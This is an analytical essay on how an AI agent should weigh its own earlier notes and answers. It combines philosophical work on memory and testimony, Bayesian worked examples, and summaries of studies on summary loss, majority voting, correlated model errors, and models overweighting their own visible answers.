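Suppose the agent starts a new session and finds the line "the library is safe" in its notes from last month, referring to a code package that the migration uses. The agent might adopt its earlier credence under Spohn's backward-looking principle, but the note doesn't record that credence.

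Barnett argues in *Is Memory Merely Testimony from One's Former Self?* that reading such a note differs from remembering. A detective concludes from some clues that Professor Plum committed a murder, and tells the chief of police without recalling the clues. The detective's reasons are still the clues, whereas the chief's only reason is the detective's word. Years later, after forgetting the case, the detective finds Plum's name in his old diary, and now he too has only the detective's word.

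Barnett then imagines a diary with two entries, one its owner believed for good reasons and one for bad reasons. If the owner has forgotten the reasons and reads only the conclusions, it would be irrational to believe one entry and doubt the other. Whether the original reasons were good makes no difference unless the owner has some sign of it.

The notes give the agent no evidence for the line about the library, even if a model's notes are more like part of its mind, which is especially plausible when they load automatically at the start of every session. Andy Clark and David Chalmers made a similar claim about Otto, a man with memory loss who looks everything up in a notebook. Barnett doubts that the notebook's contents are among Otto's beliefs, but he accepts that if they are, the notebook should have the same standing as memory. But in Barnett's version, Otto writes down both the museum's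 address and who gave it to him, while the line about the library has no such source.

The agent should therefore treat the line as testimony, and how much to trust it depends on how it came about. Suppose, as with the script, that the agent's credence that the library is safe would be 50% without the note, and that ordinary inspections clear 95% of safe libraries and 20% of harmful ones. Each later row differs from the first in one respect.

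| What the agent knows about the note | Credence that the library is safe |
|---|---|
| It wrote the note after an ordinary inspection | 0.83 |
| Source: there is a 50% chance that a summariser made the line up | 0.66 |
| Date: there is a 30% chance that the library has changed since | 0.73 |
| Confidence: it was 60% confident after inspecting, and such estimates are well calibrated | 0.60 |
| Checks: it also ran the library on an isolated machine, and the two checks together clear only 2% of harmful libraries | 0.98 |

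The credence in the second row is 0.5 × 0.83 + 0.5 × 0.5, on the assumption that an invented line is no evidence either way. The credence in the third row is based on the assumption that a changed library is as doubtful as one the agent has never inspected. The exact numbers matter less than their range, since the same four words can justify a credence anywhere from 0.60 to 0.98. An agent that needs to be 90% confident before it uses the library should go ahead in only one of these cases.

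The agent can usually recover some details the note leaves out, such as which version of the library is installed and when it last changed. It can also inspect the library again, but that won't tell it how thorough the old inspection was. *KVMem* (2026) gives a general reason why a summary can't answer every later question. If a summary is shorter because it discards information, two different histories can produce the same summary. The agent could have written "the library is safe" after reading every file in the library or after reading only the description on the front page, so it can't tell from that line whether it checked the installation code.

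Qualifications are especially easy to lose. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) argues that compression keeps the general pattern and discards exact numbers, edge cases and exceptions first. It could easily reduce "safe unless it runs with administrator rights" to "safe", losing the exception that mattered at step 53.

Losing the source of a conclusion also prevents later corrections. In an example of Harman's that Weatherson discusses, Karen draws a reasonable conclusion from misleading evidence and then forgets the evidence. Later she learns something that would have shown her that the evidence was misleading, but she no longer knows that her conclusion depended on that evidence, so she keeps the conclusion. Harman thinks this is rational, since people can't keep track of their grounds for everything. An agent often can, by adding a few words to its notes. If it writes "safe according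 to scanner X" and later learns that scanner X misses a common kind of attack, it will know that it has to check again.

This argument doesn't require rechecking every note. Like Podgorski, Weatherson sees no need to reopen a settled question without a positive reason, and he doesn't count the passage of time as one. He mentions, as a possible counterexample, forecasting research suggesting that people who adjust their estimates more often end up more accurate. But the library gets new versions over time, and people discover new faults in it, so an old date on a note is a reason to check at least the version number.

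### How often agents' notes mislead them

*CompAct-Bench* (2026) measured how much of the information an agent needs survives compaction. Annotators read the full history of a task up to the point of compaction, listed every separate piece of information needed to continue, and looked for each piece in the compacted context. Of these pieces, 69.1% survived, 25.3% were missing and 5.6% were distorted, so about one in thirteen of those that still appeared was distorted. An agent can sometimes recover a missing piece from its files, but a distortion is harder to notice because nothing appears to be missing.

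Min and Chen found that agents usually failed while following their own summaries rather than departing from them. In 29 of the 35 failed runs they examined, the action that caused the failure carried out a specific entry in the agent's summary. This doesn't show how often summaries mislead agents, because agents presumably follow their summaries in successful runs too.

Agents can also underuse their notes. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the memory system supplied the correct, most recent value in 55 test episodes, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them. The same pilot study added outdated records to several memory designs. This did statistically significant harm in only one design, which had a harm score of 0.25. Another design, which used a language model to extract facts for storage, scored 0.20, but this was not significant after correction for multiple tests. An earlier version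 that extracted facts with fixed text patterns scored at most 0.05, because the patterns rejected corrupted records that the language model accepted.

Telling an agent to trust its notes more, or less, would therefore fix one kind of error and worsen the other. The agent needs some way to tell good notes from bad ones, but the text of an outdated note may look normal. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 400 scenarios in which later information made an earlier memory outdated. The models often accepted an outdated assumption when a user's question took it for granted. They also had trouble recognising that a change in one fact should cast doubt on related memories. An agent might make the same mistake with two notes that read "the library is safe" and "upgraded the library to version 3". The second note doesn't contradict the first, but it removes much of its support.

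### Lost evidence and evidence that never existed

Suppose one agent inspected the library and then lost the details, while another never opened it and assumed it was safe because it is popular. The first had good grounds for its conclusion and the second had much weaker ones, but both can leave the line "the library is safe". A later session that sees only this line should have the same credence in both cases because it can't tell them apart, just as the person with the false belief about Hannibal can't tell which belief is false. The session may then make what *CompAct-Bench* calls an "unverified commitment", in which an agent acts on an unresolved hypothesis as if it were established.

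The best time to prevent this loss is when the agent writes the note, because it still knows whether its conclusion is a guess or a finding. Suppose an agent has ten notes, each calling a different library safe. Seven record inspections, which are right 83% of the time, and three record guesses, which are right half the time. If the agent can't tell which are which, its credence that any given library is safe should be about 0.73. If it requires 0.8 before it uses a library, it has to inspect all ten. If the three guesses had been labeled "guess", it could rely on the other seven notes and inspect only three libraries.

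## How much should an earlier answer count in a fresh look at the question?

Once the agent has inspected a library again, it has two answers, one from its notes and one it has just reached. It can treat them like the testimony of two witnesses in court. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes the philosopher C. I. Lewis's point that agreeing testimonies can justify a verdict even if no single one would be enough. But they add much less if one witness heard the story from the other.

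Bayes's theorem gives the weight of the earlier answer. Let S be the claim that the library is safe, *old* the earlier answer, and *new* the result of the fresh look:

$$\frac{P(S \mid new, old)}{P(\text{not-}S \mid new, old)} = \frac{P(S \mid new)}{P(\text{not-}S \mid new)} \times \frac{P(old \mid S, new)}{P(old \mid \text{not-}S, new)}$$

The last fraction is the weight of the earlier answer. If it is 1, the agent should ignore that answer. An earlier "safe" has more weight if the earlier look was accurate, and if it used evidence that the fresh look lacks. It has less weight if the two looks tend to make the same mistakes.

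### When the two answers agree

Suppose each answer is right 70% of the time, and the library had a 50% chance of being safe before either look. Both answers are "safe". The table shows the probability that "safe" is correct if the second answer is independent of the first, copies it half the time at random, or always copies it.

| Second answer | Both right | Both wrong | Probability that the shared answer is right |
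|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.845 |
| Copies half the time | 0.595 | 0.195 | 0.753 |
| Always copies | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

In the second row, the first answer is right with probability 0.7. The second answer is then also right if it copies the first or is right independently, so both are right with probability 0.7 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.595.

The second answer is 70% accurate in every row, so a developer can't detect copying by measuring its accuracy. But copying makes the second answer much less useful. After one answer, the agent's expected squared error is 0.21. An independent second answer reduces it to 0.181, whereas one that is copied half the time reduces it only to 0.199, little more than a third of the improvement.

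Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, warns novices against simply counting how many experts hold a view. A follower who would repeat a guru's opinion whether or not it was true adds no evidence, as in the last row of the table. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that the principle behind this argument, that agreement adds no evidence without independence, is not always true.

One reason is that a copier may be good at choosing what to copy. Suppose half of the agent's notes come from careful inspections, which are right 90% of the time, and half from hasty ones, which are right 50% of the time. A second run never opens the library and judges the notes only by how they read, endorsing 90% of the careful ones and 50% of the hasty ones. The notes it endorses are right about 76% of the time, compared with 70% for all the notes.

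### When they disagree

If two independent answers are equally accurate and they disagree, each has a 0.5 probability of being right, regardless of which came first.

Now suppose the earlier look was 90% accurate because it had more evidence, such as a security report that is no longer available, and the present look is 70% accurate. The probability that the earlier answer is right is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.3}{0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.7} \approx 0.79$$

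The agent should therefore favor its earlier answer, though less confidently than before. This is true even if the second look has a random 50% chance of copying the first. A second answer that differs from the first can't be a copy, so the agent should give it full weight. This makes a change of mind stronger evidence than a repetition, unless something else, such as a user's insistence, caused the change.

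The 0.79 also depends on the two looks making their mistakes independently. If the fresh look had all the information the earlier one had and reasoned from it without error, the earlier answer would have no weight. The earlier answer keeps some weight when the fresh look is imperfect, because it may reflect something the fresh look missed.

The agent can't tell which case it is in from the credences alone. *Argument Screens Off Authority* notes that one can't calculate the probability of a claim given two pieces of evidence just from its probability given each one separately. If two looks each led to a credence of 0.8 from the same page of documentation, the right credence may still be 0.8. If they relied on independent evidence, the right credence is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. In *Mixing Expert Opinion*, Weatherson (2021) gets different results for pairs of experts depending on how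 one thinks they are related. His guiding principle is to try to update on the evidence each expert had.

### Why a check should not see the answer it is checking

If a model's first answer is in its context when it answers again, the second answer may copy it, and the model's situation shifts from the first row of the table towards the last. The model may also reread the evidence with the old conclusion in mind. The second answer may be just as accurate, but its agreement with the first is weaker evidence that both are correct.

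Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. Each review received an F1 score, which combines the share of errors it found with the share of its findings that were real. A second review in the original session, with the first review visible, scored 21.7%, while a review in a fresh session, given only the piece itself, scored 28.6%. These two reviews were also in different languages, which may explain part of the gap. A single review in the original session scored 27.1%, not significantly worse than the fresh one, so reviewing twice seems to be more of a problem than reviewing in the same session.

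People who want a fresh second guess can wait until they have partly forgotten the first. The psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, then asked them to guess again. Averaging the two guesses reduced the mean squared error from 555 to 508 when the second came immediately, and from 542 to 447 when it came three weeks later. *Measuring the crowd within again* (Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues, 2014) confirmed that averaging helps in both cases. The benefit of waiting is less certain, because in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, a study of people matching unfamiliar faces, a delay didn't significantly increase the gain from averaging. A model doesn't need to wait, because an application can start a fresh run.

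### Voting over samples

In 2022, Xuezhi Wang and co-authors proposed a method they called self-consistency, in which a model works through a problem several times separately, with some randomness, and the most common final answer is used. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), choosing the most common of 40 answers raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%.

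*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) explains that the method assumes several routes lead to the right answer, while errors lead to different wrong answers. The right answer can then win the vote even if the model reaches it only 30% of the time, because no single wrong answer gets as many votes.

Voting is now routine, and *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) calls it the standard approach in competition mathematics. Developers also use the level of agreement as a confidence score. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, lists systems that use this score to decide whether to pass a question to a more expensive model, how many more samples to draw, or whether to decline to answer.

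But runs that can't see each other may still make the same mistakes. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on three quarters of all questions and 10% of the time on the rest, where it has a blind spot. Its overall accuracy is again 70%. If two separate runs agree on a yes-or-no question, the probability that they are right is

$$\frac{0.75 \times 0.9^2 + 0.25 \times 0.1^2}{0.75 \times (0.9^2 + 0.1^2) + 0.25 \times (0.1^2 + 0.9^2)} = \frac{0.61}{0.82} \approx 0.744$$

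This is slightly worse than the 0.753 for a second answer that copies half the time. More runs barely help, because one question in four falls in the blind spot. Even if a thousand runs agree, the probability that they are right is no higher than 0.75. Separate runs are still better than letting the second run see the first answer. If the second run also copied the first answer half the time, the probability that two matching answers are right would be only 0.72.

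There is a standard formula for how much information correlated answers contain. If *N* estimates each have an error variance of σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is σ²[1 + (*N* − 1)ρ]/*N*. An average of independent estimates would have variance σ² divided by their number, so the *N* estimates are worth

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With ρ = 0.3, eight answers are worth about 2.6. However many answers there are, they can never be worth more than 1/ρ.

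Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured this correlation for 15 open-weight models on 529 questions that call for rough numerical estimates. Once they subtracted the model's average error on each question, the remaining errors of separate runs were practically independent. But that average error made up most of the error in each run. Across questions, the errors of two runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.906, so 30 runs were equivalent to about 1.1 independent runs. Averaging 30 answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. If the runs had shared no error, the reduction would have been at least 74%.

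These were mostly small models, and rough estimation may be an especially bad case for averaging. School mathematics, which Wang and co-authors used, was a much better case, and *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) attributes their large gain to errors that were closer to independent than to fully correlated. Larger models can also repeat the same errors across runs. In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026), a majority vote over three runs of a Gemini model scored 77.4%, while a single call scored 78.5%, because two or more runs often misread a scene in the same way.

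If the model's most common answer is wrong, each extra vote makes the wrong answer more likely to win. On a yes-or-no question that a model gets right 40% of the time, the majority of three answers is right 35% of the time. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting made small models less likely to answer correctly on most problems in a set of hard science questions. Ding found that when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's sampled answers to a question from the same set agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

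GPT-4.1 doesn't reason at length before it answers. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested the effect of reasoning by switching it on and off in two Qwen3 models without changing their weights. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. But the models were also wrong less often, and the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. Agreement between runs of a reasoning model may therefore deserve trust mainly because the model is accurate. When the model is wrong, its other runs are less likely to reveal the error than they would be without reasoning.

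Using a different model helps only partly, because different models often make the same errors. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's data, errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59, which makes 30 answers worth about 1.65 independent ones. Either similar training text or misleading questions could explain this, and the correlation alone doesn't show which is responsible. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Weaker models in the vote can explain some of that gap, but the vote would have cancelled more of their errors if those errors had been less correlated.

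### Calibration and full deference

So far the earlier answer has been a plain yes or no with a known accuracy. If the agent also recorded a credence, it might simply adopt it. Let *K* be everything the agent knows now, apart from the earlier credence. Adopting that credence is right if

$$P_{\text{now}}(A \mid P_{\text{earlier}}(A) = r,\ K) = r$$

This is the backward-looking reflection principle with present knowledge added, and it is closely related to calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which the forecast was 70%, and likewise for every other probability. Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson (2025), in *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships*, use the reflection principle to explain why calibration makes forecasts trustworthy.

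An agent should defer fully to its earlier credence only if that credence is calibrated given everything the agent knows now, and a good overall record doesn't guarantee this. Suppose an agent was 90% confident in each of its earlier answers to 100 yes-or-no questions and got 90 right, so its credence was perfectly calibrated. It now takes an independent second look that is 70% accurate. On average, the second look agrees with the earlier answer on 66 questions, and the earlier answer is right on 63 of them. The two disagree on the other 34, and the earlier answer is right on 27 of those. Once the agent knows the result of the second look, its credence in the earlier answer should therefore be about 0.95 if the two agree and 0.79 if they disagree. It should stay at 0.9 only if the second look is uninformative.

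A credence that isn't calibrated can still be useful. Derr and colleagues discuss a system in Wisconsin that predicts whether pupils will finish school on time. Its probabilities were poorly calibrated, but pupils in its "high risk" category graduated less often than the others. Similarly, an agent can treat an earlier credence of 0.9 as 0.75 if that is how often such answers were right, and then adjust for anything it has learned since.

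### When reuse is worth the risk

An agent that rechecked every earlier result would do a lot of work twice. Suppose a task has ten steps, and the agent gets each one right 90% of the time. All ten steps are right in only 35% of runs, so an agent that starts over after every failed run needs about 29 steps on average. If it can recognise correct steps and keep them, it needs about 11.

Real checks also accept some wrong results. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, analyse an agent that checks each new result, keeps the first one that passes, and gives up after *R* rejections at the same step. As long as all earlier steps are right, let *q* be the highest probability that the check rejects an attempt, and ε the highest probability that an accepted result is wrong. The probability that all *N* steps end up right is then at least

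$$\left[(1 - q^R)(1 - \varepsilon)\right]^N$$

In their example, a task has 100 steps, the check rejects half of all attempts, the agent may try each step up to 12 times, and one accepted result in 5,000 is wrong. The whole task then succeeds more than 95% of the time and takes fewer than 200 attempts on average.

More retries make it less likely that the agent gets stuck, but they don't make the accepted results any more accurate. If the same check accepts one wrong result for every nine right ones, this ratio is the same on the first attempt and the twelfth. For a guaranteed success rate of 1 − δ, the error rate among accepted results must be low enough:

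$$\varepsilon < 1 - (1-\delta)^{1/N}$$

For 95% reliability, this limit is about 0.5% per step over ten steps and 0.05% per step over a hundred. These limits assume the worst case, where the agent never repairs an error it has accepted. A stricter check might meet them, but it also uses more resources and may reject more correct results. If complete runs are already reliable, checking can use more resources than it saves.

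In Liu and colleagues' experiments, four DeepSeek models solved the second of two mathematics problems 57.2% of the time when the prompt included an answer to the first, and 36.2% when it didn't. This doesn't show how much reusing an earlier answer helps in practice, because the second problem didn't depend on the first and the two prompts gave different instructions.

For a single result, the agent can compare the time a recheck takes with the time it would save on average. After the inspection at step 3, the probability that the script is harmful was about 0.17. If a harmful script would take ten minutes to clean up after, the expected cleanup time is under two minutes, so a five-minute recheck isn't worthwhile even if it catches every problem. If the cleanup would take an eight-hour day, the expected cleanup time is about 82 minutes. The same recheck is then worthwhile even if it catches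 only a tenth of the harmful scripts that the first inspection missed, because it still saves about eight minutes on average.

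## Do language models give their own earlier answers too much weight?

When a model still has everything it used to reach an answer, seeing that answer again should add very little to its confidence. If the model becomes much more confident in a claim just because it sees that it made the claim earlier, it is giving its own judgment too much weight.

### Hiding a model's first answer

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested this with geography questions. Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model from Google, first chose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. A second prompt repeated the question and added advice from an invented language model, whose stated accuracy ranged from 50% (pure guessing) to 100%. The advice agreed with the first answer, contradicted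 it, or was replaced with "xx". The model could see its first answer in half of the trials, and in the other half "xx" replaced it. Hiding the first answer wouldn't work with people, because they would remember what they had said.

Averaged over all three kinds of advice, the model changed 32.5% of its answers when they were hidden and 13.1% when it could see them. When the advice was blank, it never changed an answer it could see. On a harder version of the task, GPT-4o changed 35.2% of hidden answers and 0.7% of visible ones after blank advice.

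These rates alone don't show that the models trusted themselves too much. The researchers sampled each model's answers at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities. A model that gives one latitude 60% and the other 40% will therefore often pick a different one the second time. The new pick is no more likely to be right than the old one, so keeping the first answer does no harm here.

The confidence scores are better evidence. Kumaran and colleagues rescaled the probabilities that the model gave to the two options to match its accuracy as closely as possible. When the first answer was hidden and the advice blank, the model's final confidence in that answer was almost exactly right on average. When the answer was visible, its confidence was 0.21 too high. The model kept all its answers in this condition, so it was no more accurate than before.

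This effect is large enough to raise a credence of 0.75 to 0.96. If an independent model that is right 75% of the time had given the same answer, the correct credence would be 0.5625/(0.5625 + 0.0625) = 0.9. Seeing its own answer again therefore raised the model's credence more than an independent second opinion should have.

After contrary advice, the model also changed only 39.2% of visible answers, compared with 85.0% of hidden ones. This partly offset its tendency to overreact to such advice. Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview also changed visible answers less often than hidden ones, by an average of 16.7, 15.3 and 24.5 percentage points respectively. A small DeepSeek model couldn't follow the advice, so its results are little evidence of whether visibility mattered. Kumaran and colleagues published a later version of the study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*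 in 2026. Its two main findings were again that models were too confident in visible answers and reacted too strongly to contradiction.

### The same answer under another name

To test whether the model had just copied the visible answer without rereading the question, Kumaran and colleagues asked it which of two numbers was even and, in some trials, replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. It changed 74.5% of the wrong answers and only 8.8% of its own correct ones, so it was not just copying. But it kept about a quarter of the wrong answers, even though the question was very easy.

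Another possibility is that text in the context has more influence than knowledge stored in the weights. To test this, the researchers invented cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so that both the facts and the first answer were in the context. The effect remained, and disappeared only when they told the model that the first answer came from a different model of similar size.

| First answer | Changed when hidden | Changed when visible |
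|---|---|---|
| The model's own, real cities | 32.5% | 13.1% |
| The model's own, invented cities | 33.2% | 17.2% |
| Attributed to another model | 31.3% | 33.2% |

Christensen's and Hedden's views call for this test of impartiality, and the model fails it. It gave a lot of weight to its own answer and none to the other model's, when it should have given more weight to the other model's. A different model of similar size is probably about as accurate, and its answer would contain some new information, while the model's own answer contains almost none.

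But besides changing the name, the control prompt included a warning that the other model's accuracy was unknown. The original prompt included no such warning about the model's own answer, so the warning may explain some of the difference. A cleaner control would state the same accuracy for both authors.

It is also unclear whether the model believes its answer more or is just reluctant to contradict it. The confidence score is based on the probability that the model writes a particular letter after "My final answer is:". In conversation, people who have just answered a question and heard nothing new usually repeat their answer. A model that has learned this habit would be very likely to repeat itself even if its opinion about the latitude hadn't changed. People have no such habit with other people's answers, so the authorship control would give the same result under either explanation. Asking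 the model to bet on the latitude after seeing its answer could help distinguish the two.

*LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (Zhuang, 2025) found a similar bias in agents that evaluate options. The bias was stronger when the agents perceived that they were in control, which fits an explanation based on commitment, since being in control of a choice doesn't make it more likely to be right. The bias also varied a lot with the wording of the prompt, and may be weaker in larger models.

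### Confidence as willingness to stand by an answer

The confidence a model states in words may also depend more on its commitment to an answer than on whether the answer is correct. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer questions and rate their confidence. Later, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know". The models didn't know they would face this choice when they rated their confidence.

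One can test such ratings by picking a correct answer and a wrong one at random and checking which has the higher rating. In four models that answered without extended reasoning, the correct answer had the higher rating only 53–65% of the time, where chance is 50%. The ratings were 5 to 26 percentage points better at separating answers the model later kept from those it withdrew. The probabilities the models gave to the answer options were better at picking out correct answers, at 62–80%, and usually predicted the later choice about equally well.

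The ratings might predict the choice better just because the model withdraws every answer below some level of confidence. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the ratings that the option probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the model's choice, but barely beat chance at predicting whether the answer was correct. In Gemma 4 31B, shifting the model's internal state in a direction associated with stated confidence also changed how often it withdrew answers.

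When an agent writes "90% confident" in its notes for a later session, the figure may reflect how firmly the agent would have stood by its answer more than how likely the answer was to be right. This is another reason to record what the agent checked as well as how sure it was.

The gap appeared in four models without extended reasoning (Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B) and in four that reasoned at length (GPT-oss-120B, Kimi K2 Think, Gemini Flash 3 preview, and Qwen 3 235B with reasoning on). The experiment with hidden answers used only models from 2024 and early 2025, so we can't infer from it how strong the bias is in the leading models of late 2026.

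### How one answer affects the next

An earlier answer can also influence a model's answer to a different question. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, measured this in 22 open-weight models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Mistral series, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Three were base models, which are trained only to continue text. The other 19 were instruction-tuned, meaning they were trained further to follow instructions.

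Each conversation contained two yes-or-no questions about the same subject, such as "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess mainly a hobby?" Armstrong filled in the first answer as if the model had given it, then compared the model's response to the second question after a "Yes" and after a "No". The two versions of each conversation differed only in that one token. The experiment covered 120 subjects, from chess to lawyers, with 30 ordered pairs of questions about each, or 3,600 pairs in total.

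Armstrong calls the size of the effect the coupling:

$$\kappa = \ell_{\text{Yes}} - \ell_{\text{No}}$$

Here ℓ<sub>Yes</sub> is the log-odds of answering "Yes" to the second question after a first "Yes", and ℓ<sub>No</sub> is the same log-odds after a first "No". The log-odds is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "Yes" to the probability of "No". If the model says "Yes" to the second question 73% of the time after a first "Yes" and 50% of the time after a first "No", the coupling is ln(0.73/0.27) − ln(0.50/0.50), or about 1.

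Changing the first answer shifted the probability of a second "Yes" by 6 to 22 percentage points on average in 21 of the models, and by 71 points in the smallest Qwen3 model. In 15 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, a first "Yes" made a second "Yes" less likely for most pairs.

A positive or negative coupling isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone who calls chess a sport has some reason to deny that it is mainly a hobby. Armstrong's main prompt also had the model answer as a randomly selected adult in an opinion survey, so the first answer is evidence about which adult the model is playing. A person who thinks most lawyers are dishonest, for example, will probably also find them untrustworthy. The experiment therefore shows that earlier answers influence later ones, but not that they do so too strongly. And because the first answer always appeared as the model's own, we can't tell whether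 someone else's answer would have had the same effect.

Armstrong adds an account of where the influence comes from. At each layer of a language model, every token has a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which later layers and later tokens can use. If the list is treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number, a direction is a fixed pattern of changes to the numbers, such as raising the first by 2 for every 1 the second falls. For each question, Armstrong took the numbers at the answer token after "Yes" and subtracted the numbers after "No". Averaging these differences over many questions gave one shared direction for each layer.

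Ablating a direction removes the information the model carries along it. Suppose a token's list has only two numbers, (3, 4), the direction runs along the first, and the first number averages 1 in ordinary text. Ablation replaces the 3 with that average, so the list becomes (1, 4). Doing this in both conversations removes the difference between them along that direction and leaves everything else the same.

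When Armstrong ablated the shared direction across a range of layers, at most 17% of the coupling remained in any model. Ablating a random direction in the instruction-tuned models left at least 75%. One direction therefore carries most of the earlier answer's influence, whether the questions are about chess, food, animals or lawyers. The direction also carries part of a general tendency to say yes or no, so ablating it changed how some models answered single questions. With a milder ablation that skipped the first token of the text, 16 of the 19 instruction-tuned models kept at least 90% of their usual answers, but Qwen3-1.7B still kept only 60%.

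Models differ more in how they use the direction. Armstrong pushed the internal state a fixed distance towards "Yes" and measured the share of questions for which this made a second "Yes" less likely. After instruction tuning, that share rose from 0% to 49% in Mistral-7B, from 0% to 14% in Qwen3-4B and from 21% to 43% in Qwen2.5-7B.

The system prompt, the instruction at the start of a conversation, can matter just as much. Only 12% of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507's pairs had positive coupling when it answered as a survey respondent, compared with 81% when the prompt described it as a helpful assistant. So a measurement of how a model's earlier answers affect its later ones may not hold under a different system prompt.

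### The Martingale Score

Another way to look for excessive self-trust is to follow a model's opinion while it reasons. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, looked for belief entrenchment, which is a systematic tendency to update in favour of the view one already holds, whatever the evidence. If an agent has the martingale property, its starting beliefs don't predict its updates. He and colleagues tested this by fitting a straight line to many updates:

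$$\Delta b = \beta_0 + \beta_1\, b_{\text{prior}} + \epsilon$$

Here *b*<sub>prior</sub> is the belief before a step of reasoning, Δ*b* is the change, and ε is the part of the change that the line doesn't explain. The slope β<sub>1</sub> is the Martingale Score. If the slope is 0.1 and beliefs of 0.5 don't change on average, a belief of 0.9 rises to 0.94 on average, and a belief of 0.1 falls to 0.06. The score is only the slope, so it misses any drift that affects all beliefs equally. For example, a model that raised every belief by 0.1 would score 0 even though it violates the martingale property.

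The study covered three areas:

- forecasting questions from Metaculus and the betting site Polymarket
- opinions from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite arguments against their own views
- decisions on whether to accept papers for a machine learning conference

The models were GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. Each either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of itself, under three system prompts.

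For step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 scores were positive. They averaged 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for the papers and 0.103 for the Reddit opinions. Each score applies to a single step of reasoning. If the slope stayed the same for ten steps, two beliefs that started 0.10 apart would end up about 0.14 apart in forecasting and 0.27 apart on the Reddit opinions. Debate reduced entrenchment, but telling the models to consider that they might be wrong made hardly any difference, with an average score of 0.072 compared with 0.075 for no prompt.

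In forecasting, higher Martingale Scores went with less accurate predictions. He and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the mean squared error of the probabilities, which is 0.25 for someone who always answers 50%. Setups with a Martingale Score near 0 did slightly better than this baseline, and those near 0.04 did slightly worse. The association remained after controls for the model, the prompt and the method of reasoning, but a comparison between setups doesn't prove that entrenchment caused the errors. He and colleagues did not establish the same link for paper acceptance, possibly because acceptance decisions are themselves noisy.

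### What else could produce a positive score

A model that reasons well can still get a positive Martingale Score by correcting first guesses that were too cautious. Suppose it gives 50 claims a credence of 0.6 and another 50 a credence of 0.4, when 80% of the first group and 20% of the second are true. After reasoning, it moves its credences to 0.8 and 0.2. Its score is 2, far higher than any in the study, yet its mean squared error falls from 0.20 to 0.16.

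The forecasting results partly answer this objection. If most of the movement were justified, higher scores should go with better predictions, but they didn't. The Reddit opinions, where scores were highest, can't be checked this way because nobody has a list of correct answers. He and colleagues also report that updates moved the models' answers slightly closer to the truth on average, so at least some of the movement was probably justified.

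Random error in the measured starting belief has the opposite effect. If a measurement is too high by chance, the next one will usually be lower, and the regression treats this as a change of opinion. Suppose a share λ of the variation in measured starting beliefs is real, the rest is independent error, and β is the true slope. The expected score is then

$$\lambda\beta - (1 - \lambda)$$

With 10% noise, a true slope of 0.15 is measured as 0.135 − 0.1 = 0.035. The regression doesn't correct for this, so the true slopes may be larger than the published ones. The noise also makes differences between the areas harder to interpret, because beliefs about forecasts may just be noisier to measure than beliefs about Reddit opinions.

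The limits of the probability scale can hide entrenchment too. If a model raised every belief to a probability of 1, the lowest ones would rise the most, and its score would be −1. This may explain why the only three negative scores for step-by-step reasoning came from a prompt that told models to argue only for what they already believed.

A more serious problem is that the regression uses GPT-4o's beliefs instead of those of the model that does the reasoning. GPT-4o read the reasoning one step at a time and gave a probability after each step. It was instructed to give its own belief, as an "independent third-party observer". The starting belief was also GPT-4o's, from before it had read any reasoning. Suppose GPT-4o leans towards yes, and another model argues for yes because it learned from similar text. GPT-4o then becomes more confident, which raises the score even if the other model's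 opinion never changed. GPT-4o also wrote all its probabilities in a single response, so its earlier numbers may have influenced the later ones.

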